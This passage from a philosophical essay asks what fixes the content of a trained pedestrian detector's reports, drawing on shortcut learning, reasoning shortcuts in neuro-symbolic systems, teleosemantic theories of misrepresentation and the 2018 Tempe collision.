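The account is also useful when training and the specification diverge. The specification shows only that the report on the bus-shelter figure is wrong. The history of selection also shows that the detector did exactly what training had favoured, so a new camera or chip wouldn't help, and someone has to correct the labels and retrain it. If mud on the lens had caused the same report, the detector would also have failed to do what training favoured, and cleaning the lens would be enough. The detector succeeded with the person in the open boot even though its labels discouraged the report, so retraining on the existing guidelines could remove a response that the designers want to keep. A verifier therefore has reason to distinguish the designers' purpose, which sets the condition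 a report ought to meet, from the function that training gave the detector, which is a better guide to when a report will fail to meet it.

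## When training does not settle which property was selected for

Better labelling would have prevented the report on the bus-shelter figure, but even perfect labels can leave open what training selected a detector to report. Suppose annotators have boxed every pedestrian and nothing else, but in the training images every pedestrian is on a zebra crossing and no crossing is empty. One network might learn to respond to people and another to the stripes beneath them, and both could give identical scores on every training image. They would differ only later, at an empty crossing or when someone steps out between parked cars.

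### Equal loss

In the notation already used for a single place in the image, the loss over *n* training images is

*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This sum depends on the network only through its scores on the training images. If another network *g* gives the same scores, so that *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *g*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i*, then *L*(*f*) = *L*(*g*). A low loss therefore cannot explain why training produced the network that responds to people rather than the one that responds to stripes, or the reverse.

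The random starting weights, the network's architecture and the order of the images all help explain which property the trained network responds to. But none of them does so through the network's success at finding people, so none of them gives the network the function of detecting that property.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* does not seem to settle whether training selected for responding to people or to stripes. Sober described a toy in which balls fall through holes that let only the smallest ones reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since a small red ball would have fallen too. Similarly, if a training image had shown an empty crossing, the annotators would have left it unboxed, and the network that responds to stripes would have had a higher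 loss. This shows that the labels depended on people and not on stripes. But no such image was in the training set, so the difference in loss never arose and cannot explain the weights, whereas in Sober's toy every ball's size did determine whether it fell. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also doubts that this distinction can rescue theories of content.

Two properties are coextensive if they have occurred together in every case met so far. Fodor's 1990 objection to teleosemantics supposes that all the flies around a frog are small, dark, moving things and that all the small, dark, moving things around it are flies. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's history doesn't determine which of the two its visual system has the function of detecting. Fodor knew that this was unrealistic for frogs, but it is common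 in training images, because in any finite collection some properties always occur together.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a related dilemma for Dretske's theory, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If indicating something requires a perfect correlation during learning, the theory has no realistic account of error, because learners make mistakes while they learn. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but many more properties qualify as the content. In the crossing example, even perfect correlation doesn't determine the content, because people and stripes correlated equally well with the labels. In a passage Buckner quotes, Dretske himself warned that without a determinate function one can "always exonerate" a system by changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, if a car brakes sharply at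 an empty crossing, its manufacturer could say that the detector had correctly reported stripes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this problem from another, in which several properties each contributed to selection. Neander's example is a population of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, so each could be considered its function. In a braking system, the corresponding chain is that the detector responds to an outline in the image, it issues a report, the brakes engage, and the car avoids hitting a person.

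More data can solve only one of the two problems. Adding a few photographs of empty crossings would raise the loss of the network that responds to stripes, so training would favour the one that responds to people. But no photograph could remove the outline or the person from the explanation of why braking worked, because both contributed.

Some coextensive properties are artificial, such as "pedestrian before 2030 or letterbox afterwards". Artiga, following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, treats these as a general philosophical problem that a theory of content need not solve by itself. But stripes are not artificial, and networks often learn properties like them.

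### Networks that learned something else

The best-known experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used networks that are now old. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the researchers put stars where the moons had been, the network classified them as moons, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

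Geirhos and colleagues had earlier tested networks trained on ImageNet with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network at the time. The network could learn to use shape, however. After the researchers retrained it on images in which they had replaced the original textures with those of random paintings, its figure rose to 81%.

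Burgert and colleagues (2025) disputed what this experiment measured, arguing that pictures with conflicting cues force a choice that ordinary images do not. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in the images and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, the same sort of network relied mainly on local shape. Two careful experiments can therefore support different conclusions about which property a network responds to, even when researchers can test the network directly.

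Networks learn some properties that people cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but an existing network now assigned it to a randomly chosen category. They then relabelled each photograph with that category, so that an obvious dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have added faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and are genuine signs of the categories. This is a problem for attempts to narrow down a detector's content by considering only properties that seem natural to us, because training can favour properties we have no word for.

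Testing on new images of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They called this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many networks that score about the same on the standard test but behave differently on other images. An engineer choosing by benchmark score would have had almost no reason to prefer one of the 50, so choosing among finished networks this way does not settle which property was selected for.

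The larger a network is, the harder it may be to find out what it responds to. Landau and Keren discuss a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and a property of interest grows with the model's size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many previously reported similarities between large models disappeared. Someone who searches a very large network for units that correlate with pedestrians should likewise expect to find some by chance.

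### One decision and 27 ways to report a scene

In the crossing example, annotators labelled the pedestrians, but engineers sometimes train a module without labelling what it reports. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which reports what is in an image, with fixed logical rules that turn the reports into a decision. Labelling every reported item is expensive, so engineers often train the network on the decision alone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present. The network has one output called "red light" and another called "pedestrian", but the training data contain only the correct decision for each dashcam image.

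The road can be in four situations: it may have neither a red light nor a pedestrian, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The network can also report any of these four. Let β be the rule that gives the decision, and let α be a map from each true situation *c* to the situation that the network reports. The decisions all stay the same when

β(α(*c*)) = β(*c*) for every *c*

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses this condition to define how a network can reach the right decisions through the wrong reports. If neither a light nor a pedestrian requires the car to stop, the network has to report neither. In each of the three situations that do require stopping, it can report any of those three. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from situations to reports satisfy the condition. One is correct, and the other 26 misreport at least one situation without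 ever causing a wrong decision. Of those 26, 15 fail to report a pedestrian who is present in at least one situation.

| True situation | Reports that give the right decision for an ordinary car | Reports that also give the right decision for an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |
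| Red light and pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Unlike the crossing example, it can persist however many images the training set contains. The images may show pedestrians and red lights separately thousands of times, but the rule gives the same decision for both, so the loss is the same whichever one the network outputs. More generally, the researchers prove that a system fits the decisions as well as possible exactly when its network and rules together give the same decisions as the true facts and rules. If the rules give the same decision for different situations, more than one network can do this, even with unlimited data.

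The wrong reports matter when someone uses them for another purpose. An ambulance on an emergency call may cross a red light if there is no pedestrian. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, it will drive on when someone is in the road. Wrong reports also affect verification. Xie and colleagues proposed using a trained network to define concepts such as "stop sign" in a proof. If the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, a proof that the car stops whenever there is a "pedestrian" might be about traffic lights. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such unintended readings from cases where a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" however the car drives.

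Training on the ambulance's decisions as well leaves only 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 maps, as the last column of the table shows. In all four, the pedestrian report is right in every situation. The red-light report can still be wrong, but only when there is a pedestrian, because the ordinary car and the ambulance then both have to stop whatever the light is.

Engineers can also restrict what each report depends on. Suppose the red-light report can depend only on whether the light is red, and the pedestrian report only on whether there is a pedestrian. When there is neither, both reports have to be absent. When there is only a red light, the pedestrian report is still absent, so the red-light report has to be present to make the car stop. The same reasoning fixes the pedestrian report, so only the correct map remains. But this restriction assumes much of what it is meant to achieve. If engineers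 limited each report to one of the two facts without specifying which, a map with the reports swapped would also survive. To rule that out, someone has to connect one output to traffic lights and the other to people, which requires knowing what the outputs are supposed to mean.

A few labels may be enough to do this. In a system that learns to read digits from their sums, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to fix what that digit looks like. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds background knowledge about how the concepts are related. The 27 maps are a problem for a module that engineers train only on driving decisions, but not for most pedestrian detectors, which already have thousands of labels for their reports. Marconato and colleagues find many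 reasoning shortcuts in benchmarks but say it is difficult to estimate how common they are in real applications.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to the gap between an optimal solution and the intended meaning. A theory of content might explain what determines the meaning when several solutions are equally good.

### Treating the shortcut as the content

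Neander answers Fodor by appealing to causal sensitivity. A frog's eye responds to visible features and not to flies as such, so its signal represents those features, even if they and flies always occur together.

On this theory, the output of the network that responds to stripes means "stripes are at this place". This content is determinate, and an engineer could check it by showing the network an empty crossing. But it also makes the network's output at an empty crossing correct. By the same reasoning, if training has shaped a "red light" output to respond to both red lights and pedestrians, the output means "red light or pedestrian". It is then never wrong when it responds to a pedestrian, so the disjunction problem returns. The theory doesn't count the shortcut as an error, although it is the error a verifier most needs to find.

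D'Amour's 50 networks were trained on the same images and labels for the same purpose, but on Neander's theory their outputs would have had different contents to the extent that they responded to different features. If a manufacturer retrained a detector with a new random seed, the word "pedestrian" in its reports could change meaning without anyone noticing. If the retrained detector had learned some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, nobody could put the new meaning into words. A defender of Neander could accept all this, but then the theory would describe only what a detector responds to, and someone else would have to say what it ought to respond to.

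### Asking why the properties go together

A consumer theory can rule out the stripes more easily, because braking has saved people who were in the road, and braking for stripes alone has saved no one. But it still leaves several candidates, because "a person", "a human-sized body" and "something the car could injure" all help to explain why braking worked.

Artiga discusses the same difficulty for dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons' activity could mean "mosquito", "something small" or "something nutritious". In 2013 the philosopher Manolo Martínez proposed looking at what keeps such properties together. A mosquito's biology makes it small, winged and nutritious. These properties form what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that some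 mechanism holds together. For Martínez, the content is the smallest cluster that includes all the properties the system has the function of indicating.

Artiga objects to the proposal because some things that a state can represent, such as redness, may not be clusters, and because it doesn't exclude the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye, which also contributed to selection. Artiga therefore starts with Millikan's theory, which allows only properties that explain the consumer's past successes, and then chooses the one that best explains why the others tend to occur with it. Being a mosquito explains being small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain being winged, so the content is "mosquito".

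This gives a sensible result for a detector that controls the brakes. Being a person explains having a human outline, moving legs and a body that a car could injure, while the outline explains none of the others. Reporting a mannequin as a person is therefore an error, as it should be. But this result depends on first using the consumer's successes to exclude the crossing's stripes. For a detector that exists only for a benchmark, stripes and people explain its success equally well. A crossing also helps to explain why a person is there, and therefore why the outline and moving legs are there, so it is hard to see why "person" should count as the better explanation.

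The approach also suits some reports better than others. "Person" may be close to a natural kind, but "pedestrian" is a role that someone leaves by getting into a car. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and Artiga accepts that their neurons then represent something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", for which "bug" is a fair approximation. A module that makes a car brake for people, dogs and deer would have similarly mixed content. This is not a serious problem for an engineer, who can list all three.

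### What the designers can settle

The designers can choose between coextensive properties directly. They wanted a module that reports pedestrians, so a report at an empty crossing is false no matter which network the training produced. This works even for properties that always occurred together in the training images, because the designers already had separate concepts of a person and a crossing. The outputs of all 50 of D'Amour's networks also have the same content if their designers had the same purpose. For the intended meaning of a labelled output, appealing to the designers' purpose is the simplest answer and probably the best one, but the content is then of little use for predicting how the network will behave.

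Reports that nobody labelled are a harder case, because only their names connect them to the designers' purpose. Of the 27 maps, six give a different report for each of the three situations in which the car must stop. One of these six is correct. The other five use the wrong names but lose no information, since someone who worked out the pattern could identify the true situation from each report. The remaining 21 maps give the same report for at least two situations, so renaming the reports cannot distinguish those situations.

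Suppose the names are swapped, so that the "pedestrian" output responds to red lights and the "red light" output to pedestrians. If a name is enough to fix content, the "pedestrian" output is wrong whenever there is a red light and no pedestrian. An engineer who found the swap would more likely say that both outputs were accurate and someone had attached the wrong names. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) similarly counts shortcuts as one failure if they differ only by such a symmetry of the rules. If the engineer can fix the system by renaming its outputs, the designers' names are evidence of what the outputs mean, but that evidence can be revised and does not settle the meaning alone. The 21 maps that lose information have no accurate reading to recover, and the designers' purpose shows only that the reports do not do what they were meant to do.

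### Accepting more than one content

A state may also have several contents at once, as Bergman (2024) argues in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*. These contents make up the state's indeterminacy profile, and each sets its own standard of correctness. For a frog's signal, the profile includes both "a speck is flitting by" and "an insect is flitting by". The signal is better evidence of a speck, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. If a pellet triggers the signal, it is correct about the speck but wrong about the insect. On this view, a state can be wrong to a greater or lesser degree, and in some respects but not others.

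This account describes many detector errors fairly well. A report on a mannequin is right about the shape but wrong about the person, and engineers often find it useful to know both. The account also limits what a state can mean, because every content in the profile must pick out something that was present in the past successes and helped explain them. Bergman admits that this lets in some implausible candidates, such as the image on the frog's retina, as well as artificial properties that agree with the natural ones in every past case. He thinks teleosemanticists may exclude the artificial ones by appealing to a general distinction between natural and unnatural resemblance. But the invisible patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues show how difficult it could be to apply that distinction to a network.

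A verifier cannot use the whole profile as a premise, because the proposition *p* in a proof has to be either true or false in each situation. The verifier can instead choose the content that the proof needs, such as "a person is in the car's path", and test the detector against it. Someone has to choose before anything goes wrong. Otherwise Dretske's warning applies, and the manufacturer can choose whichever content makes the report correct.

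Some engineers respond to reasoning shortcuts in a similar way, by making the network express uncertainty. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, a network that cannot tell from its training which of several reports is right should give them equal probability. In the driving example, a scene with only a pedestrian would get a probability of one third each for "red light", "pedestrian" and "both". The car would still stop, and an ambulance would have a warning that the network can't tell these reports apart. This differs from Bergman's view that the meaning itself is unsettled, because here the outputs have settled meanings and it is only uncertain which of them applies.

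### Looking to future corrections

Buckner bases content on how a system would correct itself, whereas the earlier answers rely on the past, on present sensitivity or on what the designers wanted. On his theory, a state's content is the property that the state is likely to indicate better over time, in a given environment, through the system's own error correction when that works properly. The state can have this content even if the system never makes the corrections, as long as they are the ones it would probably make if it changed at all.

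Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory that looks only at her past abilities might say she had a concept of "cat or tiger" and made no mistake. Buckner says her concept was already about cats, because children reliably learn to make the distinction when they discover such errors.

To avoid circularity, the system must be able to detect that something is wrong without already knowing the right answer. Buckner gives the example of someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. The person expects quacking and feathers from past experience with ducks. When these do not appear, the person can tell that something was wrong and learns to rely less on the features that a decoy shares with a duck. Buckner thinks many such corrections tend to bring a state closer to a stable group of properties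 in the environment, often a natural kind.

A detector trained on labels does not correct itself in this way. Buckner sets aside such training, known as supervised learning, because a programmer or some other authority supplies the right answers, whereas a theory of content is supposed to explain what makes them right. Once the detector is installed in a car and its weights are fixed, it cannot correct anything. Buckner holds that a frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever lacks the more ambitious kind of content his theory describes, although it may have a simpler kind. The same applies to a detector that would go on reporting pedestrians at empty crossings.

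Many manufacturers could object that this leaves out the people who help correct the detector. A manufacturer can collect a fleet's errors, have staff label them and retrain the detector. Software and staff together do correct errors, and the retrained detector will probably respond less to stripes and more to people. But the staff recognise an error only because they know what a pedestrian is, so this version again relies on the designers' purpose.

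Buckner's theory fits a module that learns by predicting what its camera will show next. If such a module misclassifies an empty crossing as a pedestrian, it might predict that something will move across the road. When nothing moves, the failed prediction is evidence of the mistake, and no label is needed. The module's reports could then be about people even while it still relied on the crossing's stripes, as long as further learning would make it rely on them less.

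Even this module needs to encounter situations in which one property occurs without the other. Buckner accepts William James's 1890 observation that people would not distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. A learner with limited resources saves space by treating such properties as one. If crossings in some city were never empty and nobody walked anywhere else, no prediction would fail, so nothing would cause the module to separate people from stripes. The theory can therefore distinguish between properties that were coextensive in the training images only if they occur separately somewhere the car drives. If they never do, the choice between them would make no difference to the car's braking until the city changed.

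## Whether a misdetection is a misrepresentation

Suppose the designers' purpose settles that a detector's reports mean "a pedestrian is at this place", and the detector issues a report at an empty crossing. The report seems to be false in the way a belief can be false. The argument for this has three premises:

- The report has the function of indicating that a pedestrian is at a certain place.
- On this occasion, no pedestrian is there.
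- A state misrepresents if it occurs when the condition it has the function of indicating does not hold.

If all three are true, this misdetection is a misrepresentation.

### What the argument needs

The report can have the function of indicating a pedestrian only if selection or a designer gave it that function. Anyone who defines functions by present dispositions, as Cummins does, will deny that a detector that regularly responds to stripes has the function of indicating pedestrians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske proposed a stricter condition in 1986, that a state has a determinate content only if the creature can go on learning new ways to detect the same thing. A detector with fixed weights cannot do this, so under this condition its reports could never misrepresent anything. The condition also seems to imply that innate senses cannot make mistakes, which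 is hard to believe, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

The premise that no pedestrian is there concerns the street, but engineers score reports against labelled boxes. The score can differ from the facts on the street even when every label is right. Suppose a reported box is the same size as the labelled one but lies a distance *s* to one side, and both have width *w*. The shared area divided by the total area is then (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*), which falls below the usual limit of 0.5 when *s* exceeds a third of *w*. For a box 60 cm wide at the pedestrian's distance, a shift of 21 cm therefore counts as both a false alarm and a miss. If the report means only that someone is in the lane, it is true, so there are two misdetections and no misrepresentation. Conversely, a report of a mannequin in a region that the scoring ignores is not a misdetection, but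 it is false if it means that a pedestrian is present.

The premise about misrepresentation applies only when the function is to indicate something, since a heart that stops fails at its function without representing anything. Egan could accept that the report is wrong when glossed as "pedestrian" but deny that its selected function makes it wrong.

Some versions of teleosemantics make it hard for a working detector to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a perceptual state means whatever can cause it when the system is performing its function, or when conditions are ideal for doing so. A mannequin in bright daylight can trigger a person detector that has no fault. If daylight is ideal, the detector's report must mean "person or mannequin", and the disjunction problem returns. A defender could say that the detector isn't performing its function when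 it responds to a mannequin, but that assumes the report means only "person", which the theory was supposed to explain.

### Malfunction and falsehood

A module that works properly can still give a false report. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, give the example of an anti-aircraft missile in good working order that misses its target. They hold that whether an artefact works properly depends on what it *can* do, and one failure does not show that it lacks the capacity. Whether a report is true depends on what is in the street at that moment. There are therefore four combinations, since a working or a broken module can give a true or a false report.

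| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| The module works as selected | A woman crosses in daylight, and the detector reports her | The polished back of a tanker reflects a man on the pavement, and the detector reports a pedestrian in the lane |
| The module does not work as selected | A memory fault makes the detector report a pedestrian straight ahead in every image, and someone happens to be there | The same fault produces the same report on an empty road |

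The module is working properly when the reflection in the tanker misleads it. When the detector succeeded in the past, light travelled straight from a person to the lens. That straight path is therefore one of the Normal conditions for its reports, and the reflection violates it. Normal conditions need not be common. Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that a sperm can perform its function only where there is an ovum, which is rarely the case.

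Conditions can also be usual without being Normal. On a clear day, a bollard may look just like a child in a coat. The detector's past successes depended on things with that outline being people, so this case falls outside Normal conditions even though the weather and road are ordinary. Engineers specify an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which a system is supposed to work. A car can stay within that domain and still meet conditions in which a properly working detector reports falsely.

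The memory fault produces a true report by luck. On Millikan's account, the stuck output can still have content, because an item can derive a function from the device that made it even when the device was working badly. This is a reply to the objection that the output no longer represents anything because it would be the same whatever was in the street. The true report gives no reason to trust the next one, although testers driving along a crowded street might count many such reports as successes. Engineers could find the fault by checking the stored weights, but checking the module's internal condition would not show them the tanker's reflection.

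### When every copy behaves alike

Floridi and colleagues argue that software, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction in artefacts. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it performs less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

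Copies of a program all carry out the same instructions, so one copy cannot be less reliable than the others unless the hardware, or another program such as a compiler, is at fault. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy adds perfectly, and the mistake is in the design. Floridi and colleagues give a real example, a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* that used the name of a file the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers then failed to start, but there was no normal copy of the update to compare the faulty ones with. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to hold that anything with a function can be defective.

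This argument applies well to pedestrian detectors, since a manufacturer may put identical weights into every car. If every copy reports a certain poster as a pedestrian, none performs worse than the others. The memory fault in the table would count as a hardware failure, though the module as a whole, including its chip, would still be malfunctioning.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that the argument depends on two outdated assumptions: that engineers have complete control over what a machine does, and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and many people and programs affect how it runs. Its performance can therefore vary without a hardware failure or a design error. Two cars might use the same weights but resize images with different software, so that a faint pedestrian scores just above the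 threshold in one and just below it in the other. Complete control is even less plausible for a trained network, because a program sets the weights. But the lack of control over training does not make the finished copies differ.

Whoever is right, a detector can make a false report without being a defective copy. If every car in a fleet reports the poster, all of those reports are false. Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one way for a computation to go wrong. Showing that every car runs its detector exactly as designed would rule out some malfunctions but not misrepresentation.

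### Misses and silence

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no report that could be false, so the argument for misrepresentation does not apply. But a theory that treated only false alarms as errors would not help a verifier much.

One solution is to treat a miss as a failure of function without a false representation. In Artiga's statement of Millikan's theory, a producer has the function of helping its consumer by producing a certain state *when* a certain condition holds. A detector that produces nothing when someone is in the road fails to perform this function, but like a sentry who falls asleep, it has not reported anything false.

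Another solution is to read silence as "no pedestrian is here". Red-backed salamanders forage less when they smell chemicals that usually come from predators such as garter snakes. Artiga says the internal signal behind this response means that a predator is around, because foraging less helped only when there was one. The same reasoning seems to imply that the signal's absence means "no predator is around", since foraging is safe only then. Similarly, driving on succeeds only if nobody is in the way. This condition also passes the test that excludes gravity and oxygen from a signal's content, because driving on requires a clear road and braking does not.

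However, silence can have causes unrelated to the road. If silence alone meant "no pedestrian", an unplugged camera would represent every street as empty. Engineers can avoid this by having the module send a list of boxes for every image, even if the list is empty. An empty list is an output that can be false. If the controller drives on when it receives an empty list but slows down when no list arrives, only the empty list has the content "no pedestrian". If it drives on in both cases, it responds to a dead camera as it would to a clear road.

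The reading must also specify what area an empty list covers. Suppose a child is hidden behind a parked van. An empty list is false if it means "no pedestrian is nearby" but true if it means "no pedestrian is in view". Millikan's requirement that the producer be sensitive to what it represents favours the narrower content, since no light from the child reaches the camera. The controller then needs other evidence that nobody is behind the van.

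Counting true contents would also be a poor way to measure misses. If an empty list covers 10,000 places in an image and one of them contains a pedestrian, the list is correct for 9,999 of them even though the detector missed the only pedestrian. Engineers instead divide the number of missed pedestrians by the number present.

There is a good case for calling a miss a misrepresentation when a module sends a list for every image to a controller that relies on empty lists. The case is weaker for a simple alarm that sends nothing unless it finds someone. Calling the alarm's miss a failure of function omits nothing a verifier needs to know.

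### Thresholds that make most reports wrong

An engineer may deliberately choose a threshold that produces many false alarms. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 10, and correct outputs cost nothing. If the probability of a pedestrian is *p*, staying silent has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, and issuing a report has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). A report is cheaper when

10(1 − *p*) < 1,000*p*, or *p* > 10/1,010 ≈ 0.0099

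The detector should therefore report anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a pedestrian.

Suppose each false alarm carries a loss of 10 and each miss a loss of 1,000. A detector has 100 candidate boxes that each have a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian and 2,000 that each have a 2% chance, so on average 130 boxes contain one. Reporting all 2,100 boxes produces 1,970 false alarms, for a total loss of 19,700. Reporting only the 100 likelier boxes produces 10 false alarms and 40 misses, for a total loss of 40,100. Reporting every box therefore results in less than half the loss, even though about 94% of the reports are false alarms.

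Those false alarms can all be errors, even though the module is working as selected and the engineer has chosen the threshold well. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, observes that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye. It still has the function of protecting the eye, because a type of response may need to succeed in only a small but critical proportion of cases to persist. By this reasoning, the detector's reports can mean "a pedestrian is at this place" even if most of them are false.

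The alternative is that a report at this threshold means "possible pedestrian". This does not follow from Papineau's idea that a vervet monkey's alarm call is true when the behaviour it prompts would be appropriate to the monkey's survival. Although looking up seems appropriate whenever there is a fair chance of an eagle, he takes a call prompted by a cloud to be false, so "appropriate" has to depend on whether an eagle is there, not on how likely one was.

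The "possible pedestrian" reading also makes it very hard for a report to be wrong. If there were a 2% chance that someone was there, a report would be correct even on an empty road. If silence means that the chance is below 1%, silence would be correct when the chance was 0.5%, even with a person standing in front of the car. False alarms and misses would then no longer be misrepresentations. Raising the threshold would also change what a report means, whereas engineers who raise it think they are getting fewer false alarms about the same thing.

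The detector's scores are more naturally read as probabilities. If the module sends its scores to a controller that brakes harder as they rise, a score of 0.02 can mean a 2% chance of a pedestrian. An engineer can check this over many images, since about 2% of the boxes with that score should contain a pedestrian, but a single empty box does not show that its score was wrong.

Floridi and colleagues' account of misfunction explains why an engineer may not regard these false alarms as a fault. They say that a polluting car is not misfunctioning if burning fuel unavoidably pollutes, but that this judgement may change as cleaner cars become available at a similar cost. The false alarms might likewise come to count as a fault once a comparable detector could avoid them without missing more people. But a better detector would not change whether an earlier report was true.

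### Reports that also mean "brake"

A detector's report that goes straight to the brakes may have directive content as well as descriptive content. Millikan calls a representation with both a pushmi-pullyu representation. She illustrates the difference between the two kinds of content with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list is an inventory of what is in the bag, it is descriptive, and it is wrong when it doesn't match the contents. A shopping list is directive, so if the contents don't match it, the mistake is in what the shopper put in the bag.

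Millikan's example is a hen's food call, which makes her chicks come and eat. Its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat", because it has the function of bringing this about. Its descriptive content is "here's food now", because responding benefits the chicks only if there is food. The chicks act on the call directly, without first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat.

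In the simplest emergency braking system, a report would similarly mean both "a person is in the way" and "brake". The description can be false even though the car carries out the directive, as when it stops for a mannequin, or true even though the car doesn't, as when the brakes fail in front of a real pedestrian. So a report with a 2% chance of being true can be false as a description even though braking was the right decision.

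Millikan's account doesn't support reading the output as only an instruction to brake, because braking does its job only if a person is there. On that reading, the output would be neither true nor false, so there would be no false reports to explain. But the verifier could then check only whether the car followed its instructions, not whether they came when someone was in the road.

Artiga argues that Millikan's account makes every representation directive, because it requires the consumer to have the function of producing some effect in response. If a representation directs whatever effect it is supposed to bring about, even a box sent to a tracking program directs the tracker to update its records. On this argument, directive content would not distinguish a braking signal from any other report, but how directly the signal leads to action still would. When a planner combines a report with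 a map, a route and a predicted movement before deciding what to do, the report is much less like a hen's call.

### The Tempe collision

The test car in the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, had a planner of this kind. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. On the night of 18 March, it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the recorded data that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision and tracked her until impact.

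The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's movement from its previous positions and from what objects of that class usually do. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
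| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

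The "vehicle" classifications were false. "Other" was correct if it meant only that the system had not identified the object. But the planner treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so on a consumer theory "other" meant something more like "an object that will stay where it is". That was false of a woman walking across the road. "Bicycle" was correct if it meant only that a bicycle was there, but false if it meant a bicycle travelling along its lane, which is how the planner usually used that classification.

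Each change therefore did harm even when the new classification was more accurate than the old one. When "vehicle" became "bicycle", the system lost the record of her movement and predicted that she would stay still. That prediction was false, but the system made it as its designers had specified. Classifying her correctly for a moment would not have been enough either, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only if it classified the person as a pedestrian continuously and used the observed speed.

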